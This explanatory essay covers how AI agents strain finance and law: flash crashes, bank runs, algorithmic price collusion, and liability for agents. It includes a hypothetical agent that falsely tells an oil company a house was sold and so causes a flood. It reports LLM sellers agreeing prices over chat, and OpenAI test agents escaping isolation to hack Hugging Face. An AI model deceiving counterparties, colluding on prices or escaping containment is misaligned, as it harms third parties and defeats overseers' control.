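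Visa and Mastercard are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol for identifying agents (Adams, 2026, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*). A merchant could use such a system to check that an agent comes from a registered company, but it wouldn't show whether the person who set up the agent was the real account holder.

Employees also rely on faces and voices when deciding whether to pay. In early 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. He was suspicious until he joined a video call with deepfakes that looked and sounded like the officer and other colleagues. He made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25 million, before he checked with head office.

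Criminals impersonated executives long before they could do so on video. Victims reported about $2.8 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024 from business email compromise, fraud that uses fake or hijacked email accounts to obtain payments. Another "are you sure?" prompt would probably not have prevented Arup's loss, because its employee believed he was following orders and would have confirmed. He needed to check the request with someone he could reach independently, as he eventually did.

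The limits in Regulation E protect only consumers. An American company in Arup's position would usually be covered by state law, under which a bank and its business customer agree on a reasonable security procedure. Goodwin explains that if the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment even if it was unauthorised. In a fraud like Arup's, the bank would have a simpler defence, because a real employee authorised to make payments sent the money.

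## What did finance learn when human speed stopped being the limit?

Arup's employee sent his 15 transfers one at a time, so a phone call to head office could have stopped him after any of them. Share trading once had similar pauses. A broker who received a strange order could call the customer to check it, and other traders had those minutes to react. Few rules required this delay, because nobody could trade without it. It was never a dependable protection, though, since some dealers stopped answering the phone during the crash of October 1987.

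Programs have since taken over most of this work. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that machine-learning algorithms account for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. Exchanges have therefore had longer than most institutions to learn what happens without human delay. The two best-documented accidents involved bots that followed fixed instructions, not AI agents.

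### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Staff at two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the crash in a September 2010 report, whose summary Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints. Share prices had already fallen that day on news about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. They were worth about $4.1 billion. The program that handled the sale aimed for a fixed share of recent trading and ignored both price and time:

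contracts to sell in the next minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute

The company sold the first 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, compared with more than five hours in an earlier, similar sale that it made partly by hand.

The formula treats heavy trading as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. But many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. They soon began reselling the contracts, often to one another. If this doubled trading from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, the fund's program would try to sell 1,800 contracts instead of 900 in the next minute, although no new buyer had arrived. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price of the E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

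At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. According to IFM, a financial education body, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

Nobody can investigate a crash in five seconds. The pause probably helped because buy orders could build up while selling stopped, so it replaced human traders' delay but not their judgement. The timing is strong evidence that the pause caused the recovery, though one recovery doesn't prove it.

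Pauses had a different effect on individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop after a sharp price move so that staff could work out whether the prices were real and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. Many firms withdrew from the market. Some went back to trading by hand, but they couldn't keep up with almost ten times the usual volume and had to concentrate on a few shares.

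Sell orders kept arriving after these buyers had gone. Some were filled at placeholder prices, so a few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Dealers post these prices to satisfy a duty to quote and don't expect anyone to accept them. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels.

The futures exchange had stopped buyers and sellers together, but each firm that paused on its own removed a buyer and left the sellers. Returning control to people was a sensible precaution for any one firm, but it made the market worse when many firms did it at once. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded that the crash had "no one culprit".

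### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the firm lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. In this settlement, Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

In late July, Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still had a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that let Power Peg detect when an order was complete, without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The new software reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

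The eighth server received 212 customer orders carrying that signal on 1 August. For each one, it kept sending orders to the market without registering that earlier orders had already filled the customer's. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. It was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

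People had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. No software enforced the limit, and their monitoring screen didn't show it. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. While trying to find the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

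Knight's safeguards depended on employees paying attention as well as acting quickly. The employees were present and could be punished, but they had to understand an unfamiliar fault while the program made thousands more trades each minute. A person who only watches such a system may be able to do little to stop a growing loss.

### Halts, limits and named people

The SEC and the exchanges responded to the flash crash with trading halts for individual shares. *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'* (Gordon, 2010) describes a trial in which trading in an S&P 500 share stopped for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. About 30 of these shares had fallen that far on 6 May. A halt gives people time to check the news and their systems, but only after the price has moved.

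Price bands, which US exchanges introduced in 2013, prevent trades outside a range around a share's recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the range for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The bands partly replace a broker who would have refused to sell a $40 share for a penny.

These repairs had mixed results in later crises. On 24 August 2015 the bands triggered 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which are hard to price when trading in the shares they hold has also stopped. In March 2020 the whole US stock market halted for 15 minutes on four separate days, and it reopened each time without a repeat of the penny trades. The halts gave people time to think, but they couldn't stop prices from falling on bad news, and the S&P 500 closed 12% lower on one of those days.

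The Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that check orders before they reach the exchange. The controls must be designed to block erroneous orders and any order that would take the firm or a customer past a preset financial limit. Software therefore has to check every order as a cautious clerk might once have done.

Knight's accident happened more than a year after this rule first took effect. It provides little evidence about whether the checks work, because Knight didn't have adequate ones, but it does show that a rule can exist for some time before a firm complies. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule, less than 3% of what the firm lost in the market. The threat of such losses should have given Knight a far stronger reason to install proper checks than the fine did. A firm whose faulty program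 would mostly harm other people would have much less reason to install them if the penalty were a fine that small.

The rule also requires the chief executive to certify the controls every year. Knight's 2012 certificate didn't state that the firm's controls complied with the rule. Since 2017 the US brokerage industry's own regulator has also required the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing trading algorithms to qualify and register as traders. Such rules again put someone's job or licence at risk, which may make firms more careful beforehand, but once a faulty program is running, only a limit or an off switch can stop it in time.

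It is hard to measure how many accidents these checks have prevented, because no one can observe what a blocked order would have done. Regulators are nevertheless considering similar tools for AI agents. In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) says trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. She warns that agents reacting alike to the same trigger could make a crisis worse, and raises the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches. Limiting each firm's orders wouldn't solve that problem, because many agents could sell at once while every firm stayed within its limit.

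### Savings that customers are slow to move

Banks also rely on customers being slow to move their money. A bank lends for years but promises most depositors that they can withdraw at any time, which works only if few of them do so at once. It earns more when customers leave savings in an account that pays less interest than rival banks offer.

Egan, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Competition for Sleepy Deposits*, studied openings and closures among 12 million accounts at 89 US banks and credit unions. They estimate that about 94% of depositors are inactive in a given year, meaning they don't consider changing banks. Fewer than one closure in five happened because the customer wanted better terms. More often the customer had moved house, died or stopped using the account.

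In their economic model, this inertia accounts for 58% of the value that an average bank gets from its deposit business. If every customer were always alert, banks' average markup on deposits would fall from 0.68 to 0.32 percentage points, a difference of about $36 a year on savings of $10,000. Banks would also become less stable. For the three largest US deposit-taking banks, the estimated probability of default would be about 10 percentage points higher in normal times, and more than 20 points higher during the sharp interest rate rises of 2022 and 2023. These are the kind of probabilities investors use to price risk, and they usually overstate how often banks fail. The calculation also assumes that all customers become alert at the same time, and it doesn't include AI.

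Bank customers can already move money quickly without AI. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, lost over $40 billion in deposits on 9 March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Managers expected requests for another $100 billion the next day, but California's regulator closed the bank first. Most of the deposits were above the $250,000 limit on federal insurance, so customers had good reason to hurry. Egan and colleagues likewise found that business and larger accounts changed banks more often than ordinary ones.

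AI agents might move households' insured savings whenever another bank offered a better rate, which would gradually reduce banks' profits. They might also withdraw uninsured money at the first sign of trouble, which could start a bank run. Deposit insurance reduces the risk of a run but does not stop agents from moving savings to get better rates.

The end of savers' inertia and faster bank runs are both still forecasts, since few people let agents make even ordinary payments. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* predicts that agents will move idle savings and points to Yu'e Bao, a Chinese money-market fund that had attracted $268 billion of idle cash by 2017. Yu'e Bao shows that people will move savings when an app makes it easy, but they chose the fund themselves, without an agent. The economist Simon Johnson told a congressional hearing that AI could drain a weak bank in seconds, according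 to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs*.

Simulations suggest that the kind of AI may matter as much as its speed. Anand and colleagues simulated AI investors choosing whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Those that used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error, all withdrew even when the fund was strong enough to survive, because each bad experience during training lowered the value they assigned to staying, and further training rarely corrected it. Language models never withdrew when the fund was strong. When its condition was middling, identical models with identical instructions made different guesses about what the others would do, and their choices became hard to predict.

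In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated a bank with fifteen depositors, all run by the same language model in each simulation. They ran the simulation five times with each of seven models, and the bank failed in 77% of the runs, although it would have survived if enough depositors had left their money in. When depositors could form coalitions whose members committed to doing so, the failure rate fell to 26%. Fixed-term savings accounts already impose a similar commitment.

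The design may have made failure more likely. Each depositor gave a probability of withdrawing, and the software used that probability to decide at random. A depositor who gave only a 5% probability in each of the twelve rounds would have a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point, whereas one that chose its preferred action would stay every time. The researchers had also set up the bank so that its survival would depend on what depositors did. The 77% figure therefore shows that careful agents can cause a run together, but it is weak evidence of how often they would do so at a real bank.

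Anand and colleagues suggest circuit breakers as one remedy for AI-driven withdrawals. Circuit breakers seem easier to apply to an investment fund than to a current account, because investors can usually wait for their money while depositors need theirs for wages and rent. A bank that stops paying out also seems to confirm the fear that started the run.

### High prices without an agreement

Competition law contains a less obvious assumption about people, which is that rivals find it hard to keep prices high without talking. Rival shops break the law if they secretly agree to keep prices high, but usually not if each watches the other's prices and decides independently not to start a price war. The law firm Linklaters explains in *Agentic AI* that firms that behave alike without an agreement or similar coordination aren't acting unlawfully for that reason alone. This distinction matters less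 when the assumption holds, because investigators can look for meetings and messages, but keeping prices high without talking may be easier for programs.

Calvano and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2020. Two simulated sellers repeatedly set prices using Q-learning. Each seller's program kept an estimate of how much profit every price would eventually bring, given the prices in the previous round, and updated it after each attempt:

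new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + γ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns and γ sets how much weight it gives future profit. If γ is zero, the program can't learn that cutting its price today will provoke a price war tomorrow. With a high γ, the programs learned to charge more than competing firms would and to punish a rival that cut its price, although nobody had instructed them to do either and they couldn't communicate.

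Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, re-ran this experiment with a stricter test. They copied a market in progress, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared the other seller's response with what it did in the original. A seller that maximized only its current profit would respond with a price cut about 30% to 45% as large. The Q-learning seller's cut was 130% as large, and the first seller lost money by undercutting. Average prices had settled about 73% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

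Dou, Goldstein and Ji reported a similar outcome in simulated financial markets, according to Fortune (2025). Traders who know what an asset is worth make more money together if they all hold back, because heavy buying pushes up the price they pay. In Tran and Yu's two-trader version, a cartel would trade about 25% less than competing traders would and earn 12.5% more. Dou and colleagues' programs learned to hold back without instructions. In some markets, they had learned to punish aggressive trading. In others, they had stopped making bold trades after bad luck with them early on, which the researchers called "artificial stupidity", according to The Decoder's *AI trading bots can independently learn to coordinate for higher profits*. In both cases, trading volume fell and prices became a less accurate guide to value.

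Tran and Yu's re-test supports the second explanation. In their main trading experiment, when one trader was forced to make an aggressive trade, the other didn't react at all, and the trade was profitable. Of the nine language models they tested as pricing agents without further training, only one punished price cuts. Some kept prices high through crude habits, such as choosing similar numbers whatever the currency unit.

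Researchers disagree about how much this distinction matters. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that high prices harm customers whatever process produces them. Tran and Yu reply, in effect, that the remedy depends on the process. If rivals keep prices high out of habit, a seller can profit by undercutting them, so competition may solve the problem, but a seller that expects rivals to punish a price cut has no such incentive. Both arguments seem right, but the first is about harm to customers and the second is about what a regulator should do.

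Keppo and colleagues also raise the main objection to these experiments, that laboratory sellers are usually too few and too alike. They ran a pricing experiment with language models and varied the sellers. They instructed "patient" sellers to care about long-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
| Two patient models | 22% |
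| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weakened the effect, as did increasing the number of sellers to four or five. But pairing a large model with a smaller one hardly changed it, because the smaller model followed the larger one. A town with two petrol stations is therefore probably at more risk than an online market with fifty sellers. Keppo and colleagues cite some field evidence that an earlier generation of pricing software increased profit margins only when every local competitor had adopted it.

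In some experiments, agents did make an agreement. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, simulated sellers were told to maximise their total profit and could use a chat channel. Models from every major developer used it to agree on minimum prices. One proposed to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". Nair (2026), in *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?*, reports that a May 2026 study from New York University also observed agents coordinating prices, but doesn't say how often. She adds that the agents' written reasoning showed they had developed intentions of their own, but Tran and Yu found that most agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

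A chat log would give investigators the kind of evidence they are used to, though they would still have to connect the agreement to the companies. MLex (2026) reports that Daniel Glad, a criminal enforcement official at the US Justice Department, said in May 2026 that using machines for these conversations doesn't change who is accountable. He was especially interested in competitors that share one pricing system. If they knew the system would use their confidential data to set one another's prices, that could support a finding of agreement, according to Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code*. The department had already brought a civil case against RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords. In a 2025 settlement, the company agreed to limit its use of private rental data and accept a court-appointed monitor, according to Daily Journal's *DOJ antitrust official warns AI pricing systems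 could trigger criminal collusion cases*.

Glad's approach could cover landlords who knowingly send private rent data to the same system, but probably not two shops whose separate agents each learned, from public prices alone, that undercutting the other is unprofitable.

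## Who is at fault when no person was careless or meant harm?

When two shops' agents keep prices high without an agreement, the people involved may not have broken competition law. Accident law and criminal law have a similar difficulty, because liability usually depends on whether somebody was careless or meant to do wrong.

Suppose an American homeowner goes away for three weeks in January and asks an AI agent to cut her household spending. The agent belongs to a budgeting service, which built it on a language model from an AI developer. Because nobody will be home, the agent cancels a heating oil delivery. It avoids a $150 cancellation fee by telling the oil company that the owner has sold the house. The tank runs dry, a pipe freezes and bursts, and the water does $40,000 of damage to the house next door.

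A human house-sitter who did this would probably have to pay for the flood damage and might have committed a crime by lying about the sale. The neighbour can't sue a program, so she needs to find a person or company that is legally responsible.

### How negligence works

To succeed in a negligence claim, the neighbour must show that someone owed her a *duty* of care, that they *breached* it by being careless, that the breach *caused* the flood, and that she suffered *damage*. The damage is easy to prove, and people generally owe a duty of care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm, but the breach is difficult to prove.

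Courts judge carelessness by comparing the defendant with a "reasonable person", an imaginary person of ordinary prudence. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an Englishman ignored warnings that his haystack near his neighbour's cottages might catch fire. When it did, he argued that he had used his best judgement. The court held him to the standard of ordinary prudence.

An American judge, Learned Hand, put the test into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the employee who looked after it was away. Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Under his formula, a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

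burden of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

The best-known formula in negligence law comes from a case about a vessel left with no one on board. The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, so Hand thought it fair to expect someone to be there during working hours.

### One flood and three possible defendants

Courts rarely have exact figures, but invented ones show how the formula works. If agents like this one cause such a flood on one winter trip in 20,000, the expected loss is $40,000 ÷ 20,000, or $2 per trip. In this example, the service has 10,000 customers who travel each winter, and the developer supplies its model to three services of that size.

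| Defendant | Precaution | Burden | Probability × loss | Careless to skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner | Spend an hour of the trip reading the agent's log | $25 | $2 | No |
| Budgeting service | Have staff check every cancellation | $50,000 a winter | $20,000 a winter | No |
| AI developer | Train and test the model for household accidents | $500,000 a winter | $60,000 a winter | No |
| Budgeting service | Make the agent ask before cancelling heating fuel | $1,000 | $20,000 a winter | Yes |

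If only the three expensive precautions were available, the homeowner, the service and the developer would all have behaved reasonably, and the neighbour would bear the loss unless she was insured. A human house-sitter could have prevented the flood by thinking briefly about the weather. Without one, the remaining precautions are mostly ways of supervising the agent, which costs more.

The cheap precaution changes the result for the service. Claimants choose which missing precaution to complain about, so the neighbour's lawyer would look for one like this. The result could also change for the developer, because its training would prevent other accidents too. If those accidents would have cost another $600,000 each winter, the training would be worth its price. Spreading responsibility across several companies therefore makes fault harder to find, but doesn't always remove it.

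### Was the flood foreseeable?

The service might reply that nobody had thought of heating oil. Under negligence law, people only have to guard against risks that a reasonable person would foresee, but they can usually be liable even if the exact sequence of events was unforeseeable. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Scotland had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him. The UK's highest court allowed his claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there, even though the explosion wasn't.

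Whether a court finds an accident foreseeable depends largely on how generally it describes the accident. It's easy to foresee that an agent told to save money might cancel something a household needs, but much harder to foresee that cancelling an oil delivery would flood the house next door. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that a new, complex or obscure chain of events shouldn't excuse developers from liability.

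That seems right for companies that advertise an agent's ability to find its own way of doing things. It is less convincing for the homeowner, who may know little about how agents fail. Even under a broad view of foreseeability, a company wouldn't be liable for every accident, because it could still argue that no available precaution was worth the cost.

### Crimes and frauds that require intent

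Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced many American states' criminal laws, recognises four guilty states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) discusses one of the code's minor offences, making a false written statement to obtain property. A person commits it only if they know the statement is false or are reckless about whether it is.

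The agent's message to the oil company resembles this offence. But neither the homeowner nor anyone at the service or the developer knew about the message. Civil fraud usually requires knowledge or recklessness too. If the homeowner had told the agent to lie, she could be guilty as if she had written the message herself, so the gap appears only when no person wanted the lie.

The oil company could still claim its $150, because a customer owes a cancellation fee whether or not she meant any harm. The main things missing are punishment and the deterrence that comes with it. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out a similar gap in copyright law. A company can infringe copyright without intending to, but the highest damages, up to $150,000 per work, apply only to "willful" infringement.

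Legal scholars disagree about whether a program can intend anything. Ayres and Balkin think today's AI agents have no intentions in the human sense. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that what the law calls intention may largely be a plan or tendency to pursue a goal, which an agent can have without feelings. Courts already infer people's intentions from their behaviour. With an agent, they could also look at its instructions and the reasoning it wrote before acting, although O'Keefe and colleagues warn that this reasoning may not accurately show how the model decided.

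*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a set of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person. If the agent's log in the oil case contained a statement that claiming a sale would avoid the fee, that would be good evidence that the agent meant to deceive, but the court would still need to decide whom to punish.

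### Judging agents by objective standards

Ayres and Balkin would avoid the argument about minds. They observe that the law sometimes takes account of a person's actual thoughts to protect human freedom. For example, the US Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that prosecutors in a threats case must show that the speaker had some awareness that the words were threatening. Otherwise, people might avoid lawful speech for fear of a mistaken conviction. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no such freedom to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear.

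They would therefore presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and judge it by objective standards such as reasonable care. They would hold the people and companies that design, deploy or use the program responsible, and they think that using an AI agent instead of a person should not reduce the care anyone owes.

Whether the neighbour is compensated could depend on whose conduct the court judges. A reasonable house-sitter wouldn't cancel heating oil in January, so if the court judged the agent's conduct and treated the homeowner like an employer, the homeowner would have to pay. If the court asked whether the people behind the agent had taken reasonable care, it would apply the Hand formula again and might find that they had. Ayres and Balkin draw on both approaches. They compare users to principals, who are responsible for what their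 agents do. But they compare a chatbot that falsely accuses someone of crimes to a badly designed product, and would hold its designers liable only if they had been negligent.

Ayres and Balkin's approach gives a clearer answer about the lie. Where the law requires a human to have acted knowingly or recklessly, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained or deployed the program acted reasonably. The service might be liable if it had done nothing to stop its agent from making false statements. They cite a 2023 US Senate bill that would have gone further for breaches of securities law. It would have dropped the intent requirement and made a company liable for what its AI did unless the company had taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

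### Giving agents legal duties

An employer is normally liable for an employee's accident only if the employee did something legally wrong. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, explains that the law imposes duties on persons and an AI agent isn't one, so telling it to follow the law is "a bit like saying 'cows should follow the law'". Because the agent has no duty to break, it can't commit a wrong for which its principal would be liable.

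O'Keefe and colleagues propose treating agents as "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily rights. The law would also require agents in high-stakes settings to be built to refuse illegal orders. They write that if a knife could recognise a murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so, even though we don't blame knives for stabbings now. They are especially concerned about government agents, because immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits.

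They acknowledge that the law has imposed duties without rights before, on enslaved people, and they reject that ugly precedent as a model. They leave open whether AI systems might one day deserve legal protection.

A simpler alternative is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, as in the house-sitter comparison. O'Keefe thinks this comparison will become harder to make as agents do things that no human could, such as dealing with hundreds of people at once or handing work to copies of themselves.

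A law-following agent would have told the oil company the truth, and the homeowner would have owed $150. Nobody would need to know whether the agent had a mind, because it would never have made the forbidden false statement. The cancellation is harder to prevent this way. It was legal, and careless only because of the weather, so the agent would have had to recognise the danger itself. If the agent had a legal duty of care, failing to do so would count as a wrong, and the neighbour could try to hold its principal liable. But the agent owns nothing, so the court would still have to decide whether the homeowner or the service was the principal and should pay.

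### Agency law without a punishable agent

Agency law also seems a natural model. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of an assistant who is allowed to spend $100 on a delivery but spends $150. If that exceeded the assistant's authority, the assistant owes the extra $50. Similarly, a house-sitter who left a house unheated in January couldn't reasonably have believed the homeowner wanted that, and might owe her for the damage.

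An AI agent can't repay anyone, and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't make it more careful. The homeowner can stop using it, but it has no livelihood or reputation to lose, and the same model will keep working for thousands of other customers. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual methods of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. He calls for new legal and technical systems that make agents' activities visible and assign liability for them. Visibility would matter a lot to the neighbour, who can't see the agent's log and might never learn why the tank was empty.

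Like AI agents, companies can't be shamed or imprisoned, but they act through people who can. According to a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), this has been true of non-human legal persons for two thousand years. Her examples include Hindu idols, rivers and the *waqf*, an Islamic endowment. Each had human office-holders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, act without legal status and sometimes without an identifiable person responsible for them.

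Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, agree that applying agency law directly to AI isn't the best approach. They use it as a list of harms to avoid, and look for ways to prevent them in software. Many companies accept requests from programs through an *API*, an interface that determines what a program can ask for. An oil company could set up its API to refuse winter cancellations that the customer hadn't confirmed personally. This limit would work even if punishment couldn't deter the agent, and could be stronger than the threat of a lawsuit. But if the oil company hadn't set one up, the neighbour still wouldn't know who should pay.

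### Liability without fault

*Strict liability* makes someone pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. If the budgeting service were strictly liable, it would expect to pay $20,000 each winter, or $2 for every customer who travelled. It still wouldn't spend $50,000 on checking every cancellation, because paying for the floods would be cheaper. But the neighbour would receive compensation, and the service would have a reason to look for the $1,000 precaution even if no court would have thought of it.

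The main objection is that companies would pay for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented. The cost is trivial in this example, but an agent that could cause rare and enormous losses might become too expensive to offer. Some people would welcome that, because the price would reflect the risk, but others would worry about losing useful services.

*Product liability* in the United States is less strict than it is often described. A product can be defective because of its manufacture, its design or its warnings. Courts commonly decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its benefits and the cost of a safer design, a test close to the Hand formula. The law is also unsettled on when software counts as a product.

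The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems and programs that run online. EU countries have to write it into their national laws, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. A court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

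If the flood had happened in the EU, the neighbour could probably have claimed against the service as the manufacturer of the agent, and perhaps against the developer as the maker of a defective component. The directive covers damage to her house unless she used it only for business. It doesn't cover the oil company's lost fee. The homeowner wouldn't be liable under the directive because she didn't manufacture anything. Foreseeability would still have some influence, because the manufacturer may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Countries can restrict this defence.

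A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would combine strict liability with the house-sitter comparison. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, it would make developers of certain AI models strictly liable for some harms to third parties if a human who acted the same way would have been negligent or committed an intentional wrong. The neighbour would have a strong claim under that test if the bill covered the model and her kind of loss.

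### Companies that blame the AI

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" and rejected the argument. It ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation.

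The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but didn't say what precautions would have been enough. Its reasoning comes close to holding the company responsible for any misleading answer. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case was fairly easy because the airline was dealing with a customer through its own website. The neighbour, by contrast, has no dealings with the budgeting service, and the agent acted for someone else.

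California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, deals with the same kind of excuse. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. In a California court, the budgeting service couldn't escape liability by saying that the agent had acted on its own. But the statute doesn't change what counts as carelessness, so the service could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the flood, or that no precaution was worth the cost.

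### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No one has suggested that OpenAI's staff wanted this to happen. The main US anti-hacking law punishes intentional access, so it would be hard to apply to the staff.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, the law against conduct that endangers the public. Neither claim requires the state to prove that OpenAI meant to attack anyone. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a court to make the company change its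 practices and give up any profits from them. The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

This isn't a negligence claim, but the state makes the argument a negligence claimant would need. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were escaping. According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the company would struggle to call a loss of control a surprise, though the complaint's opening pages don't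 give the number of those incidents that came before July.

The suit differs from the oil case because it alleges carelessness in how people at one company set up and watched a test. They didn't have to predict what an agent would do for thousands of unfamiliar customers. Florida's lawsuit of June 2026 over harms linked to ChatGPT goes further in looking for a responsible human. Its claims include negligence and strict liability, and it names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable for conduct that the complaint calls reckless and wilful.

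OpenAI says that California has singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident. The comparison with other labs may not help it much in court, because if the whole industry knew that agents could escape, the risk was foreseeable. OpenAI might still argue that it took the same precautions as its competitors, which courts treat as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. Hand also considered that argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where tugboats without working radios had lost their barges in a storm. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but he held those owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

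## What happens to institutions that relied on effort to limit demand?

Someone with $40,000 of flood damage can probably find a lawyer to sue for them. A person owed $2,000 often can't, because the lawyer would cost more than the claim is worth. They could write the complaint themselves, but until recently that took days of unfamiliar work, and many people probably gave up. Courts, magazines, employers and insurers have all relied to some extent on people giving up, and AI can now do much of the work that used to put people off.

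### Effort as a limit and as a signal

Suppose that a complaint to a public office is worth $100 to the person who sends it, takes ten hours to write and takes an official one hour to review. A person has reason to send it only if:

hours of writing × value of an hour < value of the complaint

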